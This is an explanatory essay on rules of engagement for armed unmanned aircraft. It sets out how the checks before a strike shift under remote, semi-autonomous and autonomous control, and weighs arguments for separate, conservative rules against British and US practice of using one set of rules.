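# Rules of Engagement for Unmanned Combat Aircraft: Separate Drafting and Conservative Thresholds

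## How rules of engagement work and what removing the pilot changes

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives that state when military forces may use force, what conditions they must meet first, and how much and what kind of force they may use. Nearly every modern military issues them to soldiers and ships' crews as well as pilots. They also apply to unmanned combat aircraft, which are armed aircraft with no one on board. But air attack has long relied on a pilot who looks at the target and then decides whether to fire. In the early 2000s, US officers argued that aircraft without a pilot need their own rules, and that these should stay conservative, permitting fewer engagements than the law would, until the aircraft had proved reliable. Judging that argument requires knowing what the rules control in an ordinary strike, and who or what takes over each check when there is no pilot on board.

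Definitions of rules of engagement (ROE) differ in breadth. *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter in the US Army's handbook for operational lawyers, uses the definition from US joint doctrine, which covers the circumstances and limits within which American forces start or continue combat with other forces they meet. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), which officers and lawyers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States wrote for use by any country, includes more, such as limits on where forces may position themselves and which capabilities they may use. Some countries treat ROE as commands and others as guidance; American troops get them as orders. Governments generally classify the ROE of real operations, so the Sanremo handbook's unclassified menu of model rules offers a rare public view of how such rules read.

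### Law underneath, policy on top

*Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement*, published by Just Security, divides the basis for ROE into national policy, the needs of the mission and the law. This distinction is useful because governments and commanders can adjust policy and mission requirements from one operation to the next, while the law stays the same.

The law of armed conflict, also called the law of war or international humanitarian law, includes the principle of distinction, which lets an attacker target only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires forces to take constant care to spare civilians, and other rules ban unnecessary suffering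 and certain weapons. In an update to its Law of War Manual, the US Department of Defense described a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

ROE may be stricter than this law but never looser. The reasons are often political, as when a government rules out certain targets or weapons to influence opinion abroad or to keep a conflict from escalating. Cole and colleagues give examples of stricter standards: no attack in which any civilian harm is foreseeable, no attack that would probably kill more than a set number of people or any children, or an order to disable a target instead of destroying it. Such standards generally govern planned missions and do not apply when forces defend themselves.

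Commanders at every level may tighten the ROE they receive but may not loosen them. Conservative rules for unmanned aircraft would therefore require no change in the law. A US commander could impose them within his or her own command, but the Secretary of Defense would have to be informed if they restricted anything the Secretary had approved.

The mix of law and policy in rules of engagement (ROE) has recently become a subject of public dispute. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth derided "stupid rules of engagement" to generals and admirals at Quantico, and again at a news conference on March 2, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) responded that ROE must always comply with the laws of war. *Hegseth's 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) describes ROE as a formal control system that ties tactical decisions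 to strategy, law and escalation management. Neither point settles how strict the rules should be. Much of any set of ROE is policy, which a government may lawfully relax, but the law still applies. *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict*, a text for US soldiers and marines, treats ROE as further restrictions on top of the legal duties that bind troops in every operation.

### Who writes and approves the rules

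The US standing rules apply at all times and centre on self-defence. The Joint Staff first published them in 1994, and the current version dates from June 2005. The Secretary of Defense approves them, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff issues them, and the Joint Staff's operations directorate maintains them. Large parts are secret, but the Department of Defense (2023) has released a redacted copy.

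Supplemental rules adapt the standing ones to a particular operation by granting or restricting specific powers. The American system has two kinds of these "supplemental measures". The first permits certain weapons and tactics that are otherwise off limits, and only the President, the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander (the four-star officer in charge of a theatre such as the Middle East) can grant it. Lower commanders may use the second kind on their own authority, but only to impose restrictions. A planning cell of operations officers, military lawyers and weapons specialists usually drafts the ROE for an operation, and the commander approves them and is responsible for them. Each headquarters below may add its own restrictions. Just Security cites Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer, who counted as many as nine subordinate levels that expand on the standing rules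 before they reach a card in a soldier's pocket.

Aircrew must also work within tactical directives and special instructions, or SPINS. A tactical directive is an order, issued alongside the ROE, that restricts how certain units or weapons may operate, for example by allowing a munition only under stated conditions. SPINS come from the commander of the joint air forces and typically contain supplemental ROE. The standing rules call for crews to consult them when planning a mission. A rule meant only for unmanned aircraft could appear in any of these documents.

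The American rules and the Sanremo model start from opposite defaults. The Sanremo model, by Cole and colleagues, takes what they call a restrictive approach: if the ROE do not address an action, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it outside self-defence. The US standing rules are permissive. A commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic unless a supplemental measure restricts it or a higher authority has reserved the decision. If the rules do not mention a new weapon such as unmanned combat aircraft, commanders under a Sanremo-style set have at least a reason to ask before using it, whereas under the American rules the omission amounts to permission, and any extra limits have to be written down.

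### A strike by a crewed aircraft

Suppose a fighter pilot has orders to destroy a truck-mounted missile launcher near a village, and the pilot's government has declared the enemy's army a hostile force. Forces may engage a declared hostile force because of what it is, without waiting for it to do anything threatening.

Most of the rules apply before take-off. In the scheme of Cole and colleagues, planners need one rule that permits deadly force to accomplish the mission and another that permits attacks on the hostile force within a named area. Further rules may narrow the choice of weapon, for instance by prohibiting unguided bombs in certain places. The planners then work through a checklist:

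- They confirm their authority, and check that the launcher is not on a no-strike or restricted list.
- They ask whether it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, and whether its destruction would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment.
- If they expect civilian harm, they find out whether the ROE and the targeting directive allow any. They also look for another target that offers the same advantage at less risk.
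- They take all feasible precautions, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and judge whether the remaining harm would be excessive.

A wrong answer can end the attack or force the planners to find another target. If they expect no civilian harm, they skip the later questions.

Someone must also hold release authority, the power to approve firing a weapon at a target. The pilot may hold it, or a commander may have retained the relevant rule, which is then not in force until that commander activates it. The commander can activate it for a single attack, or in advance for a period, an area or a whole mission.

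In *Legal Implications of the Uninhabited Combat Aerial Vehicle*, Lazarski, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel who wanted separate rules for unmanned aircraft, gives some of the criteria a pilot must meet in the air before releasing a weapon. The pilot must positively identify the target, minimise collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property), and know of no malfunction that would keep the aircraft or the weapon from working normally. Lazarski adds that the pilot makes the final choice in a rapidly changing environment and bears ultimate responsibility for the result.

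Positive identification means being as certain as the rules require that a target is what the attacker takes it to be. Lazarski uses the term without defining it, while the Sanremo rules specify how the target must be identified. A drafter can require the pilot to see the target, require sight plus some number of other indications, or accept a stated combination from a list of thirteen that includes thermal imaging, intercepted signals and the target's track and behaviour.

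The check for malfunctions differs from the others because the Army's *Rules of Engagement* keeps safety steps for particular weapons out of ROE and leaves them to a unit's standing procedures. This division causes little trouble with a trained pilot on board, since the same person applies both sets of instructions. When the aircraft's reliability is itself the worry, drafters have to decide whether the state of the machine should become a condition of engagement.

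The Sanremo checklist ends by permitting the attack and requiring continued observation. If a bus pulls up beside the launcher during the approach, the planners' estimate of civilian harm no longer holds, and somebody has to reassess it. In a crewed aircraft, the pilot is well placed to do so.

Self-defence has its own rules. Suppose that on the way in, an air-defence battery that nobody has declared hostile turns its targeting radar on the fighter. Under the US standing rules, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces or others whom they protect, including force that directly impedes the US forces' mission. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent force of that kind, where "imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate. Either one allows forces to do what is necessary to deal with the threat, and no supplemental rule can take that right from a unit's commander. Radar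 illumination, an attack profile or an approach to within weapon range may each indicate hostile intent, but Cole and colleagues stress that no checklist can determine it, so pilots have to judge the situation.

### The same strike under three kinds of control

Lazarski distinguishes three arrangements for controlling an unmanned combat aircraft. Under full ground control, a person on the ground gives continuous input throughout the flight. A semi-autonomous aircraft needs human input only at critical points: take-off, landing, the use of weapons and some evasive manoeuvres. In the autonomous mode, people control take-off and landing directly and program the route beforehand, while on-board software handles all combat operations.

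Only the last of these makes the aircraft an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The US directive on autonomy in weapons uses the term in much the same sense. An aircraft that flies itself for hours but waits for a person to choose the target and fire is not an autonomous weapon system.

Applied to the missile launcher, the three modes distribute the checks roughly as follows.

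| Check | Pilot on board | Full ground control | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Pilot, with eyes and sensors | Operator, through sensors and data links | Operator, at the point of attack | Software, or planners in advance for a fixed target |
| Expected civilian harm | Planners, then pilot | Planners, then operator | Planners, then operator | Planners, with whatever limits software can apply |
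| Approval | Commander or pilot | Commander or operator | Commander or operator | Commander, before the attack phase |
| State of aircraft and weapon | Pilot and instruments | Operator, from transmitted data | Software in transit, operator at release | Software |
| Final decision | Pilot | Operator | Operator | No separate human decision |

Full ground control changes the least. The planners' work stays the same, and a person still decides whether to release weapons. Lazarski therefore thought this mode and the semi-autonomous one posed few legal problems, with accountability resting on the ground controller and possibly the controller's team. The operator can also use a combined air and ground picture.

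Even so, a rule written with a cockpit in mind can work badly for unmanned aircraft. The first of the Sanremo rules on identification requires "visual means" and counts binoculars, telescopes and periscopes as visual, while its companion rules list electro-optical sensors and thermal imaging as separate means. On a literal reading, an operator with a far sharper camera picture could fail a rule that a pilot with binoculars would satisfy. A drafter who notices the problem can fix it in one line.

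In the semi-autonomous mode, the same operator makes the same decision, but software has flown the aircraft to the target area. The operator may therefore see the launcher without having watched the road to the village for the previous ten minutes. Whether that matters will depend on what the sensors recorded and how much time the operator gets. Software also performs some evasive manoeuvres in this mode, so it reacts first to a threat.

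The autonomous mode removes the person at the end of the chain, so someone or something else has to make each check that person made. According to Lazarski, the aircraft must assess the situation, apply the current ROE and deliver the weapon. How much of this the software must do depends on the target. For a bridge, planners can do nearly all the identification beforehand and load the coordinates. A launcher on a truck moves, so the software has to find it and tell it apart from other trucks.

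Approval moves more easily, because a commander can already activate a retained rule for an area or a period instead of a single shot. The commander then approves a set of conditions without seeing the details of each attack, and trusts the software to recognise when those conditions hold.

Expected civilian harm is the hardest check to transfer from the pilot to planners or software. The proportionality test compares that harm with military advantage, which can change from hour to hour during a battle. Planners may make the comparison before take-off, but their answer is out of date if a bus then arrives near the target. One solution is to replace the comparison with a fixed limit of the kind commanders already sometimes impose, such as a ban on any attack with foreseeable civilian harm. Software would still have to detect people and vehicles near the target, which is difficult, but it would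 not have to weigh harm to them against military advantage. This is a practical reason for conservative rules in the autonomous mode, apart from public distrust of the machines. However, the aircraft would have to pass up some attacks that the law allows.

Nothing exactly replaces the pilot's final decision. The US standing rules describe ROE as a guide to decisions that can never replace a commander's sound judgment. A pilot supplies some of that judgment at the last moment, and may notice that something looks wrong for a reason the rules don't cover. Software can hold fire when a listed condition is not met, but how it handles unlisted conditions depends on how well planners and engineers anticipated them. Lazarski expected that if the aircraft malfunctioned and killed civilians, accountability might extend as far back as the initial operational testing.

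Even an unmanned aircraft with a human operator needs instructions written in advance, because it can lose the radio connection to its controllers, known as lost link, while carrying weapons. Lazarski called for a "safe mode" to cover lost link, engine trouble, and weapon malfunction. The aircraft might circle at a set point until its controllers regain contact, fly home and land by itself, or destroy itself at a place that planners had picked. For the last option, planners have to decide before the flight where wreckage and explosives will come down, whether the aircraft is remotely piloted or autonomous.

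Removing the pilot also changes self-defence. If the battery's radar locks on to an unmanned aircraft, an operator or a program must decide whether this shows hostile intent, and no crew's lives are at stake. Lawyers and officers disagree about whether the right of self-defence covers such an aircraft. The absence of a crew already has some weight in the standing rules when the roles are reversed. In the section on air operations, the Department of Defense lists factors for US forces to consider before using force in self-defence against an airborne object, including whether it is an aircraft or an unmanned aerial vehicle.

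## The case for separate rules and the case for one set

Lazarski made his case for separate rules before the US Air Force had fired a missile from a Predator surveillance drone. He consulted the essay's web sources on 20 and 21 January 2001, so the first version probably dates from early that year. On 16 February, a Predator hit a stationary tank with a Hellfire missile in a test. Armed Predators had attacked targets in Afghanistan by the time Aerospace Power Journal, the Air Force's professional quarterly, printed a revised version in its Summer 2002 issue.

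Lazarski accepted that forces need common ROE, but he also wanted specific ones for unmanned combat aircraft. He thought the most critical question for them to settle was who or what may release a weapon. He argued that the United States should begin with total ground control, choose its early missions and targets carefully, and progress towards full autonomy. The ROE should stay "very conservative until the system matures", and governments could relax them as people around the world got used to automated warfare. He did not draft these rules or define maturity.

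He expected the aircraft to save money and aircrews' lives, but feared that unresolved legal questions would keep them out of combat altogether. He proposed conservative rules as a way to get them into service. This is clearer in the Aerospace Power Journal version than in the first, because it ties the rules to international acceptance and keeps them in place until use of the aircraft becomes routine. Passing every technical test would not guarantee acceptance, and use of the aircraft could become routine even if they had proved little.

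### What each of Lazarski's reasons supports

The proposal rests on four worries: no one is on board to make the final check, responsibility for a mistake is unclear, the aircraft is unproven, and the public and allies may not accept it. Lazarski treated these worries together. But how strict a rule is doesn't depend on whether it applies only to unmanned aircraft, so a worry may justify a strict rule without justifying a separate one, or the reverse.

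The missing pilot matters least when a person on the ground decides to fire, and Lazarski himself saw little problem there. In the autonomous mode, drafters need written conditions to replace the pilot's final look at the target, which crewed aircraft don't require. This is a reason for separate rules, but it is a reason for strict ones only if the written conditions work less well than a pilot. That could be the case when the targets are trucks in a village, but may not be when the target is an air-defence radar in open desert.

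Accountability also supports separate rules more than strict ones. In April 2002, American F-16 pilots bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan, killing four, and the Air Force charged two pilots with manslaughter. In *The Problematic Nexus*, an essay from about 2003, Klein, a US Navy lieutenant commander, asks who would have answered for the deaths if an autonomous aircraft had dropped the bomb. It might be the programmers who wrote faulty identification software, the squadron's commanding officer, the combatant commander who authorised the aircraft's use, or all of them. Demanding more certainty before an attack would make such accidents rarer, but would not settle who is responsible when one happens. A rule that names an accountable officer for each autonomous mission would settle that, and it need not reduce the range of permitted targets. The argument leads to the strictest rule, which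 is to keep software from firing, only if a government can find nobody to name.

Unproven reliability is the best reason for stricter rules for unmanned aircraft. If nobody knows how often an aircraft's software mistakes a bus for a launcher, limiting where and at what it may fire limits the damage from its errors. Such limits have to be separate, since there is no point in imposing them on crewed aircraft that have already proved reliable. However, the relevant distinction is between proven and unproven systems, whether crewed or unmanned. A new guided bomb on a crewed fighter is unproven, while a remotely piloted aircraft with years of service may not be. Lazarski came close to saying this when he called for testing each unmanned weapon system before its first use. A restriction justified by reliability should name the system it covers and end once there is enough evidence that the system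 is reliable.

Public acceptance is harder to turn into a rule. The version in Aerospace Power Journal cites NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, which was thought to have killed about 500 civilians. Amnesty International concluded in June 2000 that NATO had broken the law, for instance by failing to suspend an attack once it knew it had hit civilians. Lazarski expected groups like Amnesty to challenge unmanned aircraft as well. But Amnesty was criticising a campaign by crewed aircraft, partly because an order to fly above 15,000 feet had made it hard for pilots to see civilians near a target. Such complaints support more careful rules for all aircraft.

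Strict ROE also do little to reassure the public if they are secret, whereas governments could publish the test results that Lazarski wanted the world to see. Allies, unlike the public, can set conditions. US aviation authorities at the time required certified pilots at the controls of unmanned aircraft outside restricted areas, under semi-autonomous or full ground control, and Lazarski thought coalition partners might demand the same. Such a demand would produce separate limits whatever Washington preferred, although they would concern flight through shared airspace more than the choice of targets.

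### Klein's recommendations

Klein cites Lazarski and shares his worry about accountability, but his list shows that rules written for unmanned aircraft need not all be conservative. He makes six recommendations:

- For now, keep a person in decisions about identification and targeting, by using only remotely piloted or semi-autonomous aircraft.
- Allow only uniformed military personnel to hold release authority and to fire.
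- When autonomous aircraft become reliable, restrict their lethal missions, for example to kill boxes, which are defined areas where forces may engage targets under set conditions.
- Give autonomous aircraft non-lethal weapons, such as high-power microwaves that degrade equipment.
- Give unmanned aircraft special designations that would allow forces to defend them.
- Generally fly them lower than crewed aircraft, to identify targets better.

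The special designations would widen the use of force. Flying lower gives a better view but exposes the aircraft to more danger. Non-lethal weapons would give a commander an extra option when killing is not justified. Only the limits on autonomy and on who may fire are conservative in Lazarski's sense.

The two officers also differ on how long the limits should last. Lazarski would relax the ROE as the system matures and the public gets used to it. Klein would reconsider autonomous operations once the technology has proved accurate and reliable, but would still attach specific restrictions, because even a reliable machine could kill the wrong people and raise the same question of who is to blame. He therefore treats the ban on autonomous attacks as temporary, but not human supervision of them.

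Klein's rule on uniformed personnel has a weaker legal basis. Defense Department comptrollers had proposed civilian operators because military personnel rotate every few years and their replacements need training. Klein answered that civilians who launch weapons would probably count as illegal combatants. Schmitt (2012) disagrees in *Unmanned Combat Aircraft Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, arguing that the law of armed conflict does not forbid civilians to operate such aircraft, but that those who do could be attacked while operating them, could be prosecuted for acts that break domestic law, and would not become prisoners of war if captured. The same would be true of a civilian in a cockpit. Moving the controls to an office makes hiring civilians more tempting, so the rule may still be good policy.

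Klein also draws on an episode from the start of the war in Afghanistan. According to press reports, General Tommy Franks, who commanded the campaign, had a Predator over a convoy carrying the Taliban leader Mullah Omar but declined to fire after his military lawyer objected. He had the Predator destroy empty vehicles nearby instead, and Omar escaped. Aerospace Power Journal treated the story as a rumour when it introduced Lazarski's essay. Klein takes it as evidence that commanders had not yet worked out how to use these aircraft. But in one of the reports he cites, Franks asked Washington for approval because civilian deaths were likely, and he would have had the same reason to ask with a crewed bomber. At most, the episode supports deciding in advance who may approve a strike by any aircraft on such a target.

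### The case for one set of rules

Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, found very few legal issues unique to unmanned combat aircraft. Whether American forces may cross into Pakistan to attack al-Qaeda, for example, is the same legal question for a drone, a piloted jet and a special forces team. Schmitt quotes Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, who said in 2010 that the rules on targeting do not depend on the type of weapon. He also quotes a UN special rapporteur, who in a report that year compared a drone's missile with a soldier's gun or a missile fired from a helicopter and wrote that the legal question in each case is whether the particular use complies with the law.

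Critics reply that a remote crew does not see the target directly. Schmitt answers that neither do pilots who fire beyond visual range, and that unmanned aircraft carry the same weapons as crewed ones. A rule that treated camera images as weaker evidence would also have to restrict many crewed aircraft.

Schmitt argues that the existing law already demands more watching and checking from a Predator's crew than from a fighter pilot, without a special rule. The law requires attackers to take feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the equipment. A Predator can stay in the air for 40 hours, and a typical mission lasts 24. Its crew can watch a man in a crowded district until he walks away from other people, as operations centres very commonly do, while a fighter pilot running low on fuel can't wait that long. Because no crew is at risk, Schmitt also thinks it reasonable to expose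 an unmanned aircraft to somewhat more danger than a crewed one if this makes identification much more certain.

Strict rules for unmanned aircraft alone could even endanger civilians. Schmitt judges that these aircraft often pose far less risk of collateral damage than crewed aircraft, artillery or ground operations, and that the law requires using one where doing so is militarily feasible and would reduce the harm. If the ROE demand more certainty from a Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, than from a fighter, a commander whose Reaper crew cannot meet the higher standard may send the fighter instead, which has less time to observe the target. Lazarski's proposal does not address this possibility. In 2001 he had no reason to expect that the unmanned aircraft would often be the safer option for civilians.

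Supporters of a single set of rules can be as strict as Lazarski. Schmitt says commanders adjust ROE to the kind of war. In a counter-insurgency, where they need local support, they require higher-level approval for strikes than in a conventional campaign, whether the aircraft is crewed or unmanned. In Afghanistan the US rules were so restrictive that strikes seldom came near the legal limit on civilian harm. A government worried about drones killing civilians can tighten the rules for all air strikes in that war.

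The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has raised an objection specific to remote control. It questioned whether operators could fully comply with the law, given that they have a limited capacity to process large amounts of sometimes contradictory data and may have to supervise more than one aircraft at a time. Schmitt described the idea that this would make other weapons preferable as speculative at best and, in the vast majority of situations, contrary to fact. He had reason to say so about the Predator and Reaper, the aircraft he was describing, because a pilot and a sensor operator shared control of each one.

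Schmitt's conclusions are about law, however, and he says that approval levels are a policy and operational construct. The law does not distinguish between types of aircraft, so governments may write separate ROE but are not required to. In practice, one country considered writing separate ROE and decided against it.

### Britain's answer

Britain's Parliament discussed armed drones in December 2012. Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Debate* (2012) quotes the Labour MP Gisela Stuart as saying that, according to The Times, her party's spokesman would ask for new ROE. In October 2013 the government revised Joint Services Publication 398, its manual on ROE, and an MP asked whether the revision reflected the use of remotely piloted aircraft. UKPOL's *Tom Watson* (2014) gives the reply of Mark Francois, a defence minister. He said the new edition made no special provision for these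 aircraft because British ROE are not tailored to types of weapon and are written to apply, as appropriate, to every weapon the forces have.

Ministers and officers have repeated this position for particular wars. In an October 2014 answer about Iraq, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Iraq* (2014), Francois told Parliament that remotely piloted aircraft operated under the same ROE as crewed ones, but he withheld the ROE themselves. In an exchange recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions*, Penny Mordaunt, then armed forces minister, gave the Commons the same assurance. She added that officials develop a separate ROE profile for each operation and classify it so that opponents cannot exploit it. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the rules for a Reaper with those for a Tornado jet. Sir David Omand, who chaired a University of Birmingham commission on drones, was careful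 to tell the Joint Committee on Human Rights only what the government "maintained" about its ROE. Still, the statements agree with one another, and the one about the manual is specific enough that it would be embarrassing if it were false.

One British rule is publicly known in outline. Air Vice-Marshal Osborn said in 2014 that Reaper crews followed exactly the same ROE as crewed aircraft, and according to AIN's *Remote Control How British Fly Armed Reaper UAV* (2014), those ROE forbade the release of a weapon from any aircraft unless the crew expected no civilian casualties. This is a very conservative rule, far stricter than the law, and Britain applied it to crewed and uncrewed aircraft alike. A common rule can still have unequal effects, because a Reaper crew that has watched a house for six hours may be able to expect no civilian casualties when a jet pilot arriving at speed cannot.

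Britain also differed from Lazarski on how to win public acceptance for an unfamiliar weapon. He hoped that special restrictions would win it, whereas British officials denied that the weapon was special. *Unmanned aerial systems on show*, a government article about a visit by the Defence Secretary, stresses that Reaper crews make decisions in real time like the crew of a traditional aircraft. It also reports a record that Lazarski did not have, of more than 54,000 hours of operations in which Reapers fired 459 precision weapons. The hours show that the aircraft could fly and keep working, but not how many of the weapons hit the right people.

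Koh's speech is the nearest American equivalent in Schmitt's account, but it is narrower because it concerns the law of targeting. A country can hold that the same law applies to all aircraft and still set tighter ROE for some of them.

The British position also depends on the pilot remaining at the centre of the decision. The University of Birmingham's *Drones are here to stay but the government must do more*, which presents the findings of Omand's commission, finds that a drone differs from a crewed aircraft only in where the pilot is, but its confidence in the safeguards in British ROE depends on the pilot keeping that central role. The argument from sameness no longer applies if the pilot is removed from the decision.

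### Rules for a weapon that chooses its own targets

In *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021), Boddens Hosang, a senior lawyer at the Dutch defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, argues that the classic system of ROE can cope with autonomous weapons but may eventually have to move from operator-oriented to weapon-specific rules. Operator-oriented ROE tell a person when to use force, more or less regardless of the weapon. If the weapon selects the target, there may be no operator when the decision to fire is made, so the drafter has to attach the conditions to the weapon's use instead. An instruction such as "fire only if you have identified the target" would become something like "use this aircraft only in this area, during these hours and against these types of radar".

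Commanders already set limits on specific weapons. Boddens Hosang gives the example of a tactical directive that forbids long-range artillery to fire in support of troops unless somebody can see the target and direct the guns. The law does not require this as long as the gunners take proper care, but commanders may impose it for political reasons, to reduce civilian harm. Nobody concludes from such a directive that artillery needs its own set of ROE. The model rules from NATO, the European Union and the Sanremo handbook also contain blanks for drafters to fill in for each operation, and drafters could use one of these blanks to limit one type of autonomous aircraft.

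Autonomy does make one distinction that he draws harder to maintain. Rules about particular weapons now regulate their effects or operational use, not how to work them. The artillery directive, for instance, may require an observer but does not explain how to aim the gun. In an autonomous aircraft, the settings that determine what the software treats as a target are part of how the aircraft works, but they also determine whom it attacks. If a drafter leaves those settings to technicians, the technicians make part of the engagement decision. Boddens Hosang adds that forces would need remarkable trust that such a weapon would not attack their own side, a practical obstacle that has little to do with civilians.

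In *Rules of Engagement as a Security Protocol*, Marcinko, of the Jagiellonian University in Poland, asks whether future "fully" autonomous weapons would need ROE separate from those for the people in the same force. He leaves the question open. Separate ROE could be instructions to commanders about when they may switch such a weapon on, or rules for the machine itself to follow. Marcinko seems to mean the second, since he goes on to ask whether these weapons could handle existing ROE and how to adapt rules that depend on the situation to automated decision-making. Instructions to commanders are much easier to write, because the people reading them can ask what they mean and commanders have long received orders about when to use particular weapons.

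Recent proposals mostly keep the existing ROE and add to them. In *Navigating the Minefield* (2025), Bell, a US Army colonel, recommends adapting current American ROE, with controls that become stricter as a weapon's autonomy increases. Bell would permit limited autonomous responses without communications, but only under strict, preprogrammed conditions. The Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* describes ROE as specific and flexible enough to regulate AI, including human control over it. The institute's *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* (2022) proposes using ordinary military control mechanisms to confine autonomous weapons to situations where their use is lawful.

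The Asser Institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?* describes a November 2024 workshop at which specialists worked through a fictional case. The resulting policy brief, *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives*, reports that they agreed that ROE remain the foundation but that AI may also require flexible directives of its own. This is expert opinion about a fictional operation and cannot replace experience with such directives in a real one. Still, the specialists started from the difficulties of AI and arrived at something close to the artillery directive.

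Bell also describes how old rules failed when applied to a new weapon. At the start of the First World War, submarines had to follow the same "cruiser rules" as surface warships, which required them to stop a merchant ship, search it, and see to the crew's safety before sinking it. Submarines were vulnerable on the surface, and in February 1915 Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles and began sinking Allied merchant ships without warning. Treaties between the wars tried to restore the cruiser rules, but the United States, which had supported them, waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Bell concludes that vague principles cannot regulate a transformative weapon and that states under pressure abandon their norms.

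The history of submarine warfare raises problems for both sides of the ROE debate. A common rule, which supporters of one set favor, may fit a new weapon so badly that its users stop obeying it. But a strict rule written specially for submarines might have been abandoned under the same pressure. The analogy is also loose, because the cruiser rules were international norms, and a government can change its own ROE quickly.

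### Whether the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute comes from the word "unmanned", which covers both remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft. Schmitt's 2012 article and the British ministers' statements concern remotely piloted aircraft, and do not address whether an aircraft that picks its own targets can simply follow rules written for pilots. Lazarski and Klein worry mostly about the autonomous mode, and both regard human control from the ground as the safe way to begin.

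Schmitt extended his legal approach to autonomous weapons in *Out of the loop*, written with Jeffrey Thurnher. The legal test there is whether such weapons comply with the norms that states already have. This is compatible with special ROE, because a lawyer can hold that autonomous aircraft require no new law and still advise a commander to keep them away from towns.

The two positions still differ on remotely piloted aircraft. Lazarski asked for specific and very conservative ROE at the beginning, when a person on the ground would still be making every decision, while Britain saw no need for specific ROE. The difference is partly due to timing, since Lazarski was writing about an aircraft with no combat record, and Francois about one that had been used in combat for years. By Lazarski's own reasoning, a combat record should count towards relaxing the rules. The British view is better for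 today's remotely piloted aircraft, because their remaining differences from crewed aircraft are mostly advantages, and a line in a directive can deal with the rest.

The case for some separate provisions is strong for autonomous aircraft, especially under the permissive American rules. But "unmanned aircraft" is too broad a category for such provisions. Boddens Hosang observes that in cyber operations, rules about computers or software in general would be meaningless. A rule for all unmanned aircraft has a similar defect, because it would bind both a Reaper and an autonomous bomber, though the main reasons for caution apply to the bomber.

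The semi-autonomous aircraft is the hard case because it satisfies everyone's stated requirement for human control. In Klein's description, it searches for the enemy by itself, and when it finds a possible target, a person verifies the identification and the conditions for firing. Because a person makes the decision, Lazarski sees little problem and the British condition appears to be met. But the operator may see only what the software has selected. If one operator supervises six such aircraft, the ICRC's concern about overload seems less speculative than it did to Schmitt in 2012, and the operator could meet a rule requiring target identification with only a few seconds' look at a screen. A drafter might then want to limit how many aircraft one person may supervise during an attack, or set a minimum time for examining the target. Rules for crewed aircraft have never needed a limit on the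 number of aircraft, because a pilot flies only one at a time.

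## How the rules are drafted and built into software

Drafters usually work from a compendium of model rules, such as the one in the Sanremo handbook by Cole and colleagues, choosing the rules an operation needs and filling in the details. Existing rules of engagement have no obvious place for a limit on how many aircraft one operator may supervise, but new rules can be added to the compendium.

### Numbered rules with blanks

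The compendium has fourteen groups of rules, each divided into numbered series. Series 30 covers attacks on military objectives, including hostile forces, and series 31 covers identifying targets. Series 57 covers zones, and series 100 covers weapons that aircraft use against surface targets. For an air operation, the handbook suggests that planners consider fifteen series in addition to the compulsory rules. No series heading mentions unmanned aircraft or software. However, many numbers are spare, including 103 to 109 in the air operations group, and planners may use them for rules that the handbook lacks.

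Each model rule permits, restricts or prohibits something. Where the details depend on the operation, the word "SPECIFY" marks a blank for the drafter to fill in, such as a range, a type of weapon, a nationality or a kind of conduct. Some of the model rules contradict each other because countries differ on law and policy, and each needs an option it can accept. If a senior commander is to retain authority over a rule, the drafter adds a line naming that commander's level.

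Rules also change during an operation. A commander who finds a rule unsuitable sends a request in a set format, and the higher authority replies with an authorisation in a different set format. People can follow a new rule as soon as they read it, but an autonomous aircraft in flight cannot follow it until somebody loads it into the software, and the aircraft may be out of contact at the time.

The handbook excludes tactical instructions from ROE and leaves missions and tasks to operation orders. This division is sensible for crewed aircraft but hard to apply to an instruction such as "turn back if the radio link fails for a minute". That would be a matter of flying procedure for a pilot, but for an armed aircraft that picks its own targets, it determines whether an attack goes ahead when nobody can stop it.

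### Whether numbered rules can carry instructions for AI

Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, and colleagues led the Asser Institute's November 2024 workshop. The experts there considered whether traditional numbered rules of engagement could include instructions specific to AI, and how the authorities who issue directives would turn technical details into guidance that forces can act on.

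*Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives*, a policy brief of February 2025, leans towards separate directives because AI is complex and unpredictable and the instructions have to fit the context. A numbered rule has to be short, and general enough for drafters to reuse in the next operation. How well recognition software works may depend on its version, its sensors, the terrain and the weather, which don't fit into a blank meant for a range or a nationality. A directive can run to several pages and apply to a single system. The Asser Institute adds that good control of military AI also requires comprehensive risk assessments and continuing training for operators.

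Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy expects more from ROE themselves. In his article for the Lieber Institute, he lists what they can fix for an AI system:

- the zone in which operators may use it, and the tasks they may use it for
- the form of human control, which may be direct, shared or supervisory
- time checks, and preset instructions to engage or not engage particular targets
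- which unexpected events the system should flag, and when the operator must report them to a superior
- decisions that the operator or commander must refer up the chain of command
- when a commander must seek legal advice, and when a changed algorithm needs a new legal review

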